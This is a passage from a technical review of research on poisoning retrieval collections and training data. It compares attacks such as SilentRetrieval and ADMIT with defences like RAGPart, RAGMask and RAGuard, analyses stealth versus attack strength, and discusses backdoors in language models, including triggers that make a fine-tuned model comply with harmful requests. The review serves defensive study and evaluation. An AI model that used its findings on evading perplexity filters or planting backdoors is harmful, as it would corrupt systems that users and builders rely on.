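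Qian tested five attacks under these same conditions on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, using a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages:

| Attack | Hit rate at 10 | Answers changed | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847.2 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
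| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |

SilentRetrieval, Qian's own attack, had the highest hit rate and the lowest perplexity of the attacks compared. Joint-GCG changed more answers but produced much stranger text. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions with 8.8 million passages, SilentRetrieval had a hit rate of 81.3% and changed 54.8% of the answers. Its passages had an average perplexity of 33.1, compared with 30.2 for clean ones.

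Qian re-implemented the four older attacks, none of which was designed for exactly these conditions. The comparison is therefore better evidence that an attack can combine readable text with a high hit rate than it is that SilentRetrieval is the strongest attack in general.

### Why a retrieved passage may not change the answer

SilentRetrieval got its passage into the first ten results for 84.6% of the questions but changed only 57.5% of the answers. This is partly because the model normally read only the first five passages, which included the planted one 76.8% of the time. If the attack could succeed only when the model read the planted passage, it changed the answer in about three quarters of those cases.

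In the remaining cases, the planted passage had to compete with genuine ones, which seems to get harder as the collection grows. When Qian increased the collection from 100,000 passages to a sample of 21 million, the hit rate fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the share of changed answers fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. A larger collection probably contains more good passages on each subject, so the model has more evidence against the false claim even when it also reads the planted one.

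A model can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the retrieved text. Qian found that planted passages often failed when they contradicted well-established constants such as the speed of light, and attributed about 18% of the failures to such cases.

The success rate lacks a clear baseline. In one test, Qian planted passages that were optimised for retrieval but didn't contain the false answer, and GPT-4 still counted 21.3% of the outputs as endorsing it. Qian calls these successes incidental. If that is the rate without a false claim, the claim accounts for about 36 of the 57.5 points. But the passages with an added false sentence, which had a hit rate of 38.2%, changed only 14.7% of the answers, less than the passages with no false claim. The scoring or the choice of false answers may be inflating the numbers, so small differences between them don't mean much.

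### ADMIT and the inverted perplexity test

In many tests of retrieval poisoning, the planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that the model reads. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case of fact-checking, where the system also retrieves good evidence. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever or the language model, and wants the system to call a true claim false or a false claim true. The tests used 100 claims from each of four datasets, which cover general knowledge, health, science and climate.

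The abstract gives an average success rate of 86% when planted passages make up 0.93 in a million of the collection, or five in 5.4 million. The 86% seems to come from tests in which the system also read only five passages. Since it retrieved nearly all the planted ones, almost none of the passages it read would have been genuine. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming the same conditions.

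The tests with ten retrieved passages are more informative. When five of the ten were planted, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against openly available models, 67% against models trained to reason at length, and 65% against commercial ones. When only one was planted, the attack flipped 21% to 48% of GPT-4o's verdicts, depending on the dataset.

The attack's success also depended on the model's prior knowledge. Wu and colleagues compared the correct verdict with the model's verdicts without documents and with clean ones. The attack succeeded 52% of the time when all three verdicts agreed, 75% when the model's two verdicts conflicted, and 98% when neither the model's prior knowledge nor the documents were enough to settle the claim. People are most likely to consult a fact-checking system about claims of the last two kinds.

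Wu and colleagues report that every successful attack also led the model to write an explanation supporting the wrong verdict. But they describe some models that gave the attacker's verdict while expressing doubts about the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with that 100% rate.

A perplexity filter could not pick out the planted passages. Wu and colleagues mixed 100 planted passages with 900 clean ones for each dataset and measured the filter's AUC, the area under the curve that plots its true-positive rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold changes. For a filter that flags high perplexity, this area has a simple meaning:

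AUC = P(a random planted passage has higher perplexity than a random clean one)

The AUC of a perplexity filter is the share of pairs, each with one planted and one clean passage, in which the planted passage has the higher perplexity. Ties count as half. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two planted passages have perplexities of 20 and 40, and two clean ones have 30 and 50. The planted passage has the higher perplexity in only one of the four possible pairs, 40 and 30, so the AUC is 0.25.

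ADMIT's AUC was 0.23, so in about 77% of pairs the clean passage had the higher perplexity and looked less normal than the planted one. At one threshold, the filter flagged more than 60% of the clean passages for removal, but less than 20% of the planted ones. This probably happened because a language model wrote the planted passages, and such models tend to produce predictable text.

Since the AUC was 0.23, a filter that flagged unusually low perplexity instead of high perplexity would have an AUC of 0.77 on the same passages. But it would also flag a lot of clear, conventional writing, and an attacker could avoid it by using slightly less predictable words. Wu and colleagues name the tokenizer but not the model that calculated the probabilities, so other researchers can't repeat the test exactly.

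Pathmanathan and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-2 as the scoring model. Clean documents had a perplexity of 143, while documents from two readable attacks on Natural Questions had 119 and 74. Gibberish computed to attack one retriever had a perplexity of 989, and gibberish for another had 5,726. For a third retriever the figure was only 113, though that attack also needed a longer search to succeed. Perplexity filters are therefore useful mainly against crude attacks.

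A perplexity filter with a threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's planted passages. Qian chose this threshold because just under 5% of clean passages exceed it, so the filter flagged planted passages only about 4 percentage points more often than clean ones. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught 14.2% of the planted passages. Human annotators flagged 22 of 150 planted passages and 11 of 150 clean ones, a difference too small to rule out chance.

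### RAGPart and RAGMask: weakening the passage before the model reads it

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that work inside the retriever. One of them, RAGPart, relies on the fact that part of an unpoisoned document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. Some retrievers are trained directly for this similarity, with a random extract and its full document treated as a matching pair. In a poisoned document, the text computed to raise its similarity to a question tends to be concentrated in a few places.

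RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments and computes an embedding for each. It then averages the embeddings of every possible group of k fragments and runs a separate search with each set of averages. The system keeps the documents that appear most often across the searches. With five fragments in groups of three, there are ten groups. If two of the fragments are poisoned, the number of groups that contain both is

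10 − 1 − 6 = 3

because one group contains neither and six contain exactly one. If the average dilutes one poisoned fragment enough to make it harmless, the planted document has an advantage in only three of the ten searches. Joining the text of the fragments before computing the embedding would be much weaker, since the poison could then act in nine of the ten groups. The calculation depends on the assumption that a single poisoned fragment is harmless. A majority is also a weaker safeguard when the system fetches several documents, because a planted document doesn't need to come first to be among them.

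RAGMask looks for the words that a document's ranking depends on. It fetches more documents than the system needs, then hides one short stretch of text at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes that stretch, and it then ranks the documents again. Suppose hiding one odd phrase lowers a planted document's similarity from 0.90 to 0.55, while hiding any stretch of a legitimate document lowers its similarity only from 0.85 to 0.82. Once RAGMask removes the phrase, the legitimate document ranks first.

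RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the attacks' success in every test, across four retrievers, four attacks, and collections of 2.7 million general documents and 57,638 financial ones. RAGPart was slightly better at keeping planted documents out. RAGMask kept slightly more of the legitimate documents but needed more computation for each question.

The tests favoured these defences in two ways. An attack counted as successful if the retriever fetched a planted document, whether or not a model would have based its answer on it, so the results cover only the retrieval condition. Each planted document also started as a random document unrelated to the question, so it would not be expected to rank highly without the added text.

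A document that simply gives the wrong answer has no such weak spot. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of one that names Berlin as the capital of France. Every part of that document contributes to its high rank, because it really is about the question. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can recognise it as poison. ADMIT's passages are mostly of this kind.

### RAGuard: leaving out one passage at a time

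A later defence can look at what each passage does to the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combine a retriever trained on examples of poisoned documents with a filter that tests each retrieved passage. The filter first has the model answer with all the passages, then has it answer again with each passage left out in turn. Each passage gets the score

score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in the model's uncertainty

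where the second term is zero if leaving out the passage makes the model less certain. The filter removes the passage with the highest score before the final answer.

Suppose a user asks who designed a bridge. Four genuine passages name Larsen, but one planted passage makes the model answer Rossi. The planted passage gets a high score because removing it changes the answer to Larsen. The genuine passages get low scores because the model still answers Rossi when any one of them is removed.

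If two planted passages name Rossi, leaving out either one may not change the answer, in which case neither looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues call this the method's main known weakness. They suggest removing passages over several rounds but haven't yet measured how well that works. Even when nobody has attacked the system, the filter may remove the most useful passage, because leaving out the only retrieved passage that contains the correct answer changes the answer.

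On Natural Questions, the filter reduced the measured attack success rate to zero at both poison rates tested, 10% and 30%. But even without a defence, the attacks succeeded only 2.9% to 10.1% of the time, depending on the poison rate. At a poison rate of 10%, the published figures are consistent with 7 successes in 69 questions before the filter and none after. Zero successes in 69 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Each result comes from a single run.

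The retriever was also weak. Even with a clean collection, it found the right document among its first five results for only 28% of the questions. The filter's harm to retrieval is clearer at a 30% poison rate, where filtering lowered this figure from 31.8% to 27.4% for the specially trained retriever.

Kumar and colleagues exclude six kinds of attack from their claims:

- attempts to influence opinions on questions without a single right answer
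- instructions to the model hidden in documents
- floods of irrelevant passages that crowd out useful ones
- backdoors
- manipulated questions
- attacks computed with full access to the retriever

The last exclusion covers the main form of SilentRetrieval. ADMIT's tests with several planted passages involve the filter's main weakness, and Kumar and colleagues list a test against PoisonedRAG among their most important next steps. The zero therefore applies only to one mild, factual attack with at most one planted passage among those the model reads.

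### Voting, combined defences and adaptive attacks

Another way to limit a planted passage is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then take a vote. Qian tested this together with two changes to the search. A hybrid search adds word overlap to embedding similarity, and a reranker is a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and sorts the candidates again. An adaptive attack here is one that Qian designed to get past the search defences as well:

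| Defence against SilentRetrieval | Answers changed | Answers changed by the adaptive attack | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | Does not apply | None |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 51.2% | 0.12 seconds |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 41.5% | 44.1% | 0.12 seconds |
| Vote over five passages | 38.2% | Not tested | 5 times the latency |
| All of these, five passages | 25.6% | Not tested | 6 times the latency |
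| All of these, ten passages | 21.3% | Not tested | 11 times the latency |

The reranker lowered the hit rate at 10 from 84.6% to 73.2%. The adaptive attack raised it to 79.4%, recovering 6.2 of the 11.4 points lost. Against hybrid search and the reranker together, it recovered 4.3 of the 17.3 points lost. The adaptive attack took about three times as long to compute each passage and raised the passages' perplexity by two or three points, leaving it far below the level a simple filter would flag.

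This adaptive attacker knew which small reranker the defender used. Qian didn't test the adaptive attack on larger rerankers, which had lowered the hit rate to about 68%, or on any defence with voting. The 25.6% figure therefore comes from a test against an attacker who didn't expect the full set of defences, and a prepared attacker would probably do better.

The 21.3% in the last row happens to equal the rate Qian measured for planted passages without a false claim. The strongest defence may therefore have removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but this assumes that the baseline is sound and would stay the same under the defence, and Qian tested neither assumption.

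ADMIT gives a very different picture of voting. With five planted passages among ten, Wu and colleagues found that a vote over single passages made GPT-4o more vulnerable on all four datasets:

| Defence against ADMIT | General knowledge | Health | Science | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| Vote over single passages | 93% | 78% | 98% | 87% |
| Vote over three groups of similar passages | 54% | 43% | 52% | 48% |
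| Grouping that includes the model's own knowledge | 33% | 47% | 62% | 43% |

The results are consistent once you count the votes. In Qian's tests, one of the five passages was planted. In the ADMIT tests, five planted passages all supported the same false verdict, while some of the genuine ones probably didn't contain enough information to support either side. If three genuine passages count against a claim and two count for neither side, the five planted votes win. Grouping similar passages helps because planted passages that resemble each other may then share one vote.

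Voting also assumes that each clean passage contains enough information to answer the question by itself. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this often isn't true, for example when the answer depends on facts from two documents. They also object that running a large model once per passage is too expensive for many services. Qian reports no figures for how the combined defences affect answers to ordinary questions, and an operator would need those figures before accepting six times the delay.

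Wu and colleagues found that agents that search repeatedly, rephrase their questions and reflect on what they find are also vulnerable. The attack's success rate rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the number of planted passages increased. Searching again doesn't provide independent evidence if the agent is searching the same poisoned collection.

### How realistic the tests are

The two main attack papers calculate the poison rate differently. Wu and colleagues divide the number of passages planted for one claim by the size of the collection. Qian counts all 3,452 planted passages, one for each test question, which gives a rate of 0.96% in the smaller collection and 0.016% in the largest. By Wu's method, the 0.96% would be about 2.8 in a million. For someone who asks one question, the number of planted passages on that subject matters more than either rate.

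Larger document collections gave only limited protection in Qian's tests. Many companies have far smaller collections, where a planted document may be the only one on its subject.

Qian also used target answers invented for the experiment. This makes it easier to tell whether the planted passage caused the answer, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could spread a lie that matters. The ADMIT results suggest that the success rate would depend heavily on the subject. An attacker would find it much harder to deny a famous fact than to lie about a new product or a local official.

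Each SilentRetrieval passage targeted one known question. About a third of the successful attacks failed when Qian rephrased the question, leaving a success rate of 38.9% across three rephrasings. A passage written for five related questions had a hit rate of 58.4%. The experiment allowed only one passage per question, but a real attacker could plant more. With three passages per question, the hit rate rose to 94.3% and the share of changed answers to 69.2%.

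The main version of SilentRetrieval requires full access to the retriever, which an attacker might have if the target uses a freely available one. When Qian computed passages for one retriever and tested them on five others, the average hit rate was 64.7%, and the attack changed 34.6% to 44.1% of the answers. ADMIT needs no such access, and its passages cost about one US cent each to produce. ADMIT is therefore more worrying for public collections, although the attacker still has to know which claim to target.

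The language models in these tests are now old. Qian's main target was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, released in 2023, and the other targets were of a similar generation. Wu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o. They also tested early reasoning models, which were no safer than the commercial models without reasoning training. It is unclear whether current models would resist better.

None of the experiments tested whether an outsider could get the passages into a real collection, because the researchers inserted them directly. Qian asked three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience whether planted passages would pass a first review on Wikipedia, and they thought 78% would. The volunteers didn't rate any genuine passages for comparison, and they saw no account names, edit histories or sources. Wu and colleagues note that real fact-checking systems also use information about who published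 a text and when, which their tests left out.

Write access differs greatly between collections. Anyone can edit many wiki pages or publish a website that a search tool may index, while a hospital may let only a few employees add documents to its treatment guidelines. An outsider would need a stolen account, a careless employee or a feed that copies in outside documents to get even a fluent passage into a closed collection.

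## The trade-off between stealth and attack strength

An attacker who makes poison harder to notice often has to accept a weaker effect. Qian's planted passages, for example, reached the first ten results less often as the limit on their perplexity tightened. In symbols, the attacker's problem is to

choose the attack a that maximises S(a), subject to D(a) ≤ d

S(a) is the success rate of attack a, D(a) is how easily a particular reviewer detects it, and d is the highest D(a) the attacker will accept. AUC is a convenient scale for D, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection).

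Suppose the attacker with the yellow square has four options:

| Attack | Attack success rate | AUC of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faint square | 40% | 0.55 |
| Medium square | 70% | 0.65 |
| Bold square | 95% | 0.80 |
| Bold square, badly placed | 60% | 0.80 |

An attacker who accepts an AUC of up to 0.70 will pick the medium square. On a graph of success against detectability, the faint, medium and bold squares form a rising line called the frontier, which shows the best success available at each level of detectability. The badly placed square lies below the frontier. Switching from it to the medium square improves both success and stealth, but only because the badly placed square was a poor attack.

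The strongest possible attack can't get weaker as the limit on detectability is loosened, because a looser limit only gives the attacker more options. That much is true by definition, but experiments are needed to show how steep the trade-off is. Where the frontier is flat, an attacker can gain stealth without losing strength.

A better detector makes the same attacks easier to notice, so an attacker can achieve less success at each limit. A better attack technique has the opposite effect. Each reviewer has a separate frontier. If a builder uses two reviewers, the attack has to stay within both limits, so the attacker's best possible success can't be higher than it would be with either reviewer alone.

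### Three ways to pay for stealth

The attacker can make each change smaller, plant fewer items, or make the content more natural.

Smaller changes weaken some attacks much more than others. When Saha and colleagues halved the limit on their perturbations, their attack's success rate fell by only about two percentage points. *RPP* (2026) describes a detector that is guaranteed to catch a poisoned image if its trigger is larger than a size calculated for that image. With triggers below that size and an unchanged poison rate, every attack tested struggled to keep a high success rate. The paper adds that no defence is needed once the success rate falls below 50%. That threshold seems too high, since a car that misreads two in five marked stop signs would still be unsafe.

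An attacker who plants more poisoned items than necessary can cut some without weakening the attack. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing pictures succeeded at least 96.7% of the time at every poison rate tested. Clean-label attacks usually leave less room for such cuts. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports two that succeeded only 48.2% and 1.8% of the time with 10% of the target class poisoned, so the researchers poisoned 50% in their main tests.

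*BadDet+* (2026) compares backdoors in systems that locate objects in pictures. Raising the poison rate barely helped one attack, Morph. It helped another, UBA, but also made the system worse at its normal task, which the owner might notice.

Making poisoned content more natural can also weaken the attack. When Wallace and colleagues removed a film title from their poisoned reviews, the success rate fell from 100% to 49%. An attacker can sometimes make up for such a loss by planting more items. The attack is then less likely to be caught by a check of each item's content, but more likely to be caught by a check for large numbers of related items.

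### Lukas and Kerschbaum's two games

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested the trade-off most directly in *Pick your Poison*. They argued that researchers had underestimated defences by evaluating detection and removal separately, although an attacker's backdoor must survive both. In their terms, over-poisoning makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, and under-poisoning does the reverse.

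They defined each property through a game, meaning a fixed procedure that ends in a score. In the robustness game, a builder collects n clean images and m poisoned ones, may filter them, and trains a model. The builder then tries to repair the model with a small set of r trusted images. The defender's score is

average of (accuracy on clean images − attack success rate)

A repaired model with 94% accuracy and a 3% attack success rate would score 0.91. Erasing the weights would remove any backdoor but also destroy the model's accuracy, so Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each repair before it lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. They counted a model as repaired if the attack then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

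In the detectability game, the experimenter trains one model on poisoned data and another on the same amount of clean data, then tosses a coin to decide which one the defender sees. The defender has the model's weights and the trusted images, but not the training data, and has to say whether the model is poisoned. Detectability here therefore means whether an auditor can detect poisoning in the finished model, not whether someone looking through the training images would notice it.

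The repair method continues training a copy of the suspect model on the trusted images. The training keeps the copy's weights close to the original weights but pushes its internal features away from the original ones. Training on the trusted images keeps the copy accurate on normal pictures as its features change. Because these images contain no trigger, nothing preserves the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

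For each class, the detector searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model choose that class but leaves the repaired copy's answers correct. An older method, Neural Cleanse, searches using only the suspect model and often finds patterns that would fool any model, including clean ones. In one case, the "trigger" it reconstructed for the aeroplane class looked like an aeroplane.

### Where more poison made the backdoor easier to detect

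The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1.23 million photographs in a thousand classes. The model was ResNet-18. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained 20 models for each poison count on CIFAR-10, apparently ten poisoned and ten clean, but only three on ImageNet. For these tests they used a small visible patch in the style of BadNets, with false labels or with correct ones:

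| Dataset | Labels of the poisoned images | Poison count | Attack success rate | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | False | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | False | 50 | 100% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | False | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | False | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Increasing the number of poisoned images from 5 to 20 made the attack both stronger and easier to detect. Beyond 20, detectability hardly rose. The slight fall in AUC from 0.80 to 0.76 is probably noise, because an AUC estimated from ten models of each kind can easily be off by 0.1.

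This plateau weakens the case against over-poisoning. A defender could repair a CIFAR-10 model poisoned with 10 images by losing about one point of accuracy, and one poisoned with 2,000 images by losing nearly two. An attacker who plants 2,000 images therefore gets a backdoor that is somewhat harder to remove and, given the plateau, hardly more likely to be noticed by an auditor.

However, a reviewer who looks at 100 random images from a dataset of 50,000 has about a 4% chance of seeing a poisoned one if there are 20, and about a 98% chance if there are 2,000. The trade-off between stealth and attack strength levels off for the model's auditor at a point where it is still changing for the data reviewer.

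### Six attacks, before and after repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum then tested six published attacks, three with false labels and three with correct ones. The repairs used trusted images equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success and AUC | CIFAR-10: success after repair | ImageNet: success and AUC | ImageNet: success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
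| BadNets (visible patch) | 100%, 0.76 | 3% | 97%, 0.97 | 4% |
| Adaptive Blend (faint overlay) | 94%, 0.65 | 0% | 56%, 0.95 | 5% |
| Adaptive Patch (partly covered patch) | 100%, 0.73 | 0% | 75%, 1.00 | 3% |
| Adv (optimised trigger, correct labels) | 98%, 0.68 | 1% | 46%, 0.55 | 2% |
| Refool (reflections, correct labels) | 38%, 0.70 | 3% | 74%, 1.00 | 1% |
| WaNet (warping, correct labels) | 29%, 0.65 | 4% | 20%, 0.63 | 1% |

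The repair worked on every attack in the table, but each repair result comes from a single run. The repair also needs a non-negligible amount of trusted data, as 2.5% of ImageNet is about 31,000 images with reliable labels. With only 1% trusted data, BadNets still succeeded 20% of the time after repair, and the two adaptive attacks succeeded 44% and 48% of the time.

On CIFAR-10 the detector was often wrong, so the defender had to repair every model to be safe, even those that didn't look suspicious. On ImageNet the attacks with false labels were harder to undo, but the detector almost always caught them. Lukas and Kerschbaum also tested CLIP, a larger model that learns from pictures and their captions. With 1% trusted data, they couldn't remove most of its backdoors within the two-point limit, and a full repair sometimes lowered accuracy by eight points. Their detector still reliably identified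 the poisoned models.

The trade-off is much less orderly across different attacks than when more poison is added to a single attack. On ImageNet, the optimised trigger succeeded more often than warping and was harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the partly covered patch succeeded more than twice as often as reflections at almost the same AUC. By the frontier definition, warping and reflections were poor attacks in these tests.

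These attacks performed poorly even though Lukas and Kerschbaum made the triggers more visible than in the original papers. They used about three times as much warping, and reflections strong enough to blur the picture, because fainter versions didn't work. A smaller perturbation clearly made these attacks less successful. In the ImageNet tests of the three attacks with correct labels, the model also trained on each poisoned image 50 times as often as normal, which an outsider can't arrange.

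### Attacks and defences that change the result

Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an adaptive attack that splits the trigger into pieces and spreads them over many images. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair with 5% trusted data, but it was easy to detect. They found no data poisoning attack that escaped both repair and detection. An attacker who controlled the training, as a dishonest contractor might, could combine strength and stealth better than an outsider, with a success rate of at least 75% after repair and a detection AUC of no more than 0.66.

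The frontier in these tests comes only from this one research group's own defences, and nobody seems to have repeated the two games since. In the decoy-shortcuts paper, by contrast, more poison made the defence work better. That defence gives the model a second branch that is meant to absorb the backdoor during training, so that the main network doesn't learn it, and the branch picked up the backdoor faster when there was more poison. Since over-poisoning helped the attacker against Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair, whether extra poison makes a backdoor more robust depends on the defence.

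### Smaller triggers in network traffic

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) studied classifiers that look for malicious software using summaries of each computer's connections over a 30-second window. The attacker adds connections to harmless training traffic, which keeps its correct label. Later, adding the same connections to malicious traffic makes it look harmless to the classifier.

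The researchers compared three versions of the trigger. The full version was a sequence of connections copied from malicious traffic. The reduced version dropped connections that weren't needed for the pattern. The generated version kept the features that carried the trigger and filled in the rest with values typical of normal traffic.

| Trigger | Success against a neural network | Difference from clean traffic | Score of an anomaly detector |
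|---|---|---|---|
| Full | About 70% | Largest | 0.056 |
| Reduced | About 40% | Middle | 0.045 |
| Generated | Over 70% | Smallest | 0.078 |

The reduced trigger fits the usual trade-off, since it was less conspicuous than the full trigger but much weaker. The generated trigger doesn't, because it was the least conspicuous by the measure of difference, used the fewest connections, and was at least as strong as the full trigger. The full trigger contained details that made it stand out without helping the model learn, so it could be made stealthier without weakening the attack. Severi and colleagues found a way to remove some of these details, but they caution that some generated connections might not be possible in real traffic.

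The triggers ranked differently under the anomaly detector, which scored highest on the generated trigger, so that one was the easiest to flag. The score is roughly the share of flagged items that are poisoned, averaged over different thresholds. Severi and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the poison is highly inconspicuous. But if about 1% of the tested data was poisoned, as in the training set, guessing would score only about 0.01. The detector would then be several times better than chance, though still too inaccurate to use alone.

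The trade-off also depended on the classifier. Against gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, all three triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time once 0.5% of the data was poisoned. Against a neural network that used automatically learned features, the attack succeeded 1.3% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 63% of the time with 10% poisoned.

### 250 documents at every model size

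All of these image and traffic experiments kept the dataset roughly the same size, so adding poison raised both the number of poisoned samples and their share of the data. The results therefore can't show which of the two matters. Lukas and Kerschbaum acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which changing the amount of clean data had mixed effects.

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

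The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues counted it as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. It never worked reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

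"Near-constant" is a fair description of the number of poisoned documents needed, but the experiment can't determine that number precisely. It tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so the true thresholds of two models could differ by a factor of more than two. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, suggest that the thresholds do differ somewhat, with larger models, if anything, needing fewer poisoned documents. The smallest model began producing gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 of them, and the two largest after about 100 to 125.

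One likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so learning from them barely interferes with the backdoor, as with the yellow square. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must go through a certain number of training steps with poison in them, which would explain why packing more poison into each step was less efficient.

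The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The curve they fitted to the results is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

for n training examples and k poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so it is only a summary of the range they tested.

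Training settings can matter more than dataset size. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made each training step 16 times smaller. The figure of 250 therefore does not hold for all training settings. Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and training on 50 to 100 corrective examples removed most of one backdoor.

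### What a fixed count does to stealth

A fixed count becomes a smaller share of the data as the collection grows. Suppose 250 poisoned documents all contain a phrase that normally occurs in 1 of every 10,000 documents:

| Documents in the collection | Poison rate | Chance that a random 10,000 include any poison | How far the phrase count is above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | 92% | 25 standard deviations |
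| 100 million | 0.00025% | 2.5% | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 10 billion | 0.0000025% | 0.025% | 0.25 standard deviations |

The same amount of poison is harder to find in a larger dataset, whether reviewers read a sample or count phrases. If the attack stays equally strong, the attacker gains stealth without needing a new technique.

However, this combines two advantages that an attacker may not be able to have together. The triggers in Souly and colleagues' experiments were odd strings that clean text practically never contains, so 250 copies stand out in a collection of any size if somebody counts strings. Each poisoned document in the main experiment also contained hundreds of random tokens, which a reader would find strange and a perplexity filter would probably flag. The researchers set no limit on detectability, so they measured how little poison a conspicuous attack needs.

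An ordinary phrase is harder to spot as a trigger, but it also appears in clean documents, which train the model to respond to it normally. In a collection of 1 million documents, the phrase from the table appears in 100 clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, so 71% of the documents containing it are poisoned. In a collection of 100 million, it appears in 10,000 clean documents, and the same 250 poisoned ones make up only 2.4%. The number of poisoned documents needed would then probably grow with the dataset, but the experiments with rare triggers can't show whether it does.

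The difficulty of an attack also depends on the behaviour it plants. Producing gibberish or switching to German is simple, but Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or a way around a model's safeguards. It also notes that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models above 13 billion parameters.

### Count, share and the clean examples

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour, a backdoor in how an agent uses software tools. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, but success became common from about 1,000. Runs with 750 often failed, even though in one setting those examples made up 49% of the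 data. Success showed no steady trend with poison rate.

This supports Souly and colleagues' main claim, but the count is several times higher. The kind of training and the standard for success also differed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the increase comes from the harder behaviour. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

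In the SilentCall runs, the clean examples taught the model when not to show the behaviour. If the poisoned examples outnumbered them, the behaviour also appeared without the trigger, so an owner could notice it in normal use. The attacker therefore needs enough poison to install the backdoor, but no more poison than clean data. A builder who adds clean data to dilute the poison may help keep the backdoor hidden.

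Evidence that success depends on the poison rate is harder to interpret. One object-detection attack in the BadDet+ tests worked on only two of the model designs, and only at poison rates above 50%. But these tests don't appear to have varied the rate separately from the number of poisoned samples, and BadDet+ notes that the compared attacks define the rate differently.

### When stealth really costs strength

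Stealth weakens an attack when the reviewer measures something the model needs to learn the backdoor. A language model has to see a rare trigger a certain number of times, and a search for unusual strings counts those occurrences. An attacker who halves the number of copies to avoid the search may end up with no backdoor. The trade-off also applies when a detector responds to the size of a perturbation, if a fainter perturbation is too weak for the model to learn from, as with warping and reflections.

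An attacker can evade a check without weakening the attack if the check measures something the backdoor doesn't need. Accuracy on clean data is the clearest example. In the digit experiments with success rates of at least 96.7%, accuracy on clean images changed by no more than 1.2 points, so a builder who checked only accuracy would see almost no trade-off. Perplexity is similar for retrieved documents, because false text can be well written. In the traffic study, the attacker could change the features that didn't carry the trigger.

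Hiding poison from one kind of review can make it easier for another to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum's visible patch succeeded 69% of the time with 5 falsely labeled images and 60% of the time with 750 correctly labeled ones. Correct labels would get the images past someone who compares labels with pictures, but the attacker needed 150 times as many images, and the trained model was easier to recognise as poisoned, with an AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.56. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

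A result for one detector therefore can't show how much stealth weakens an attack in general. A better test would hold the success rate fixed, change one property of the poison at a time, and measure detection by people, data filters and model audits together. Lukas and Kerschbaum came closest, but both of their defences work after training, and a simple check of the labels may still catch an attack that escapes one of them.

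## How planted content reaches training sets, and controls at the source

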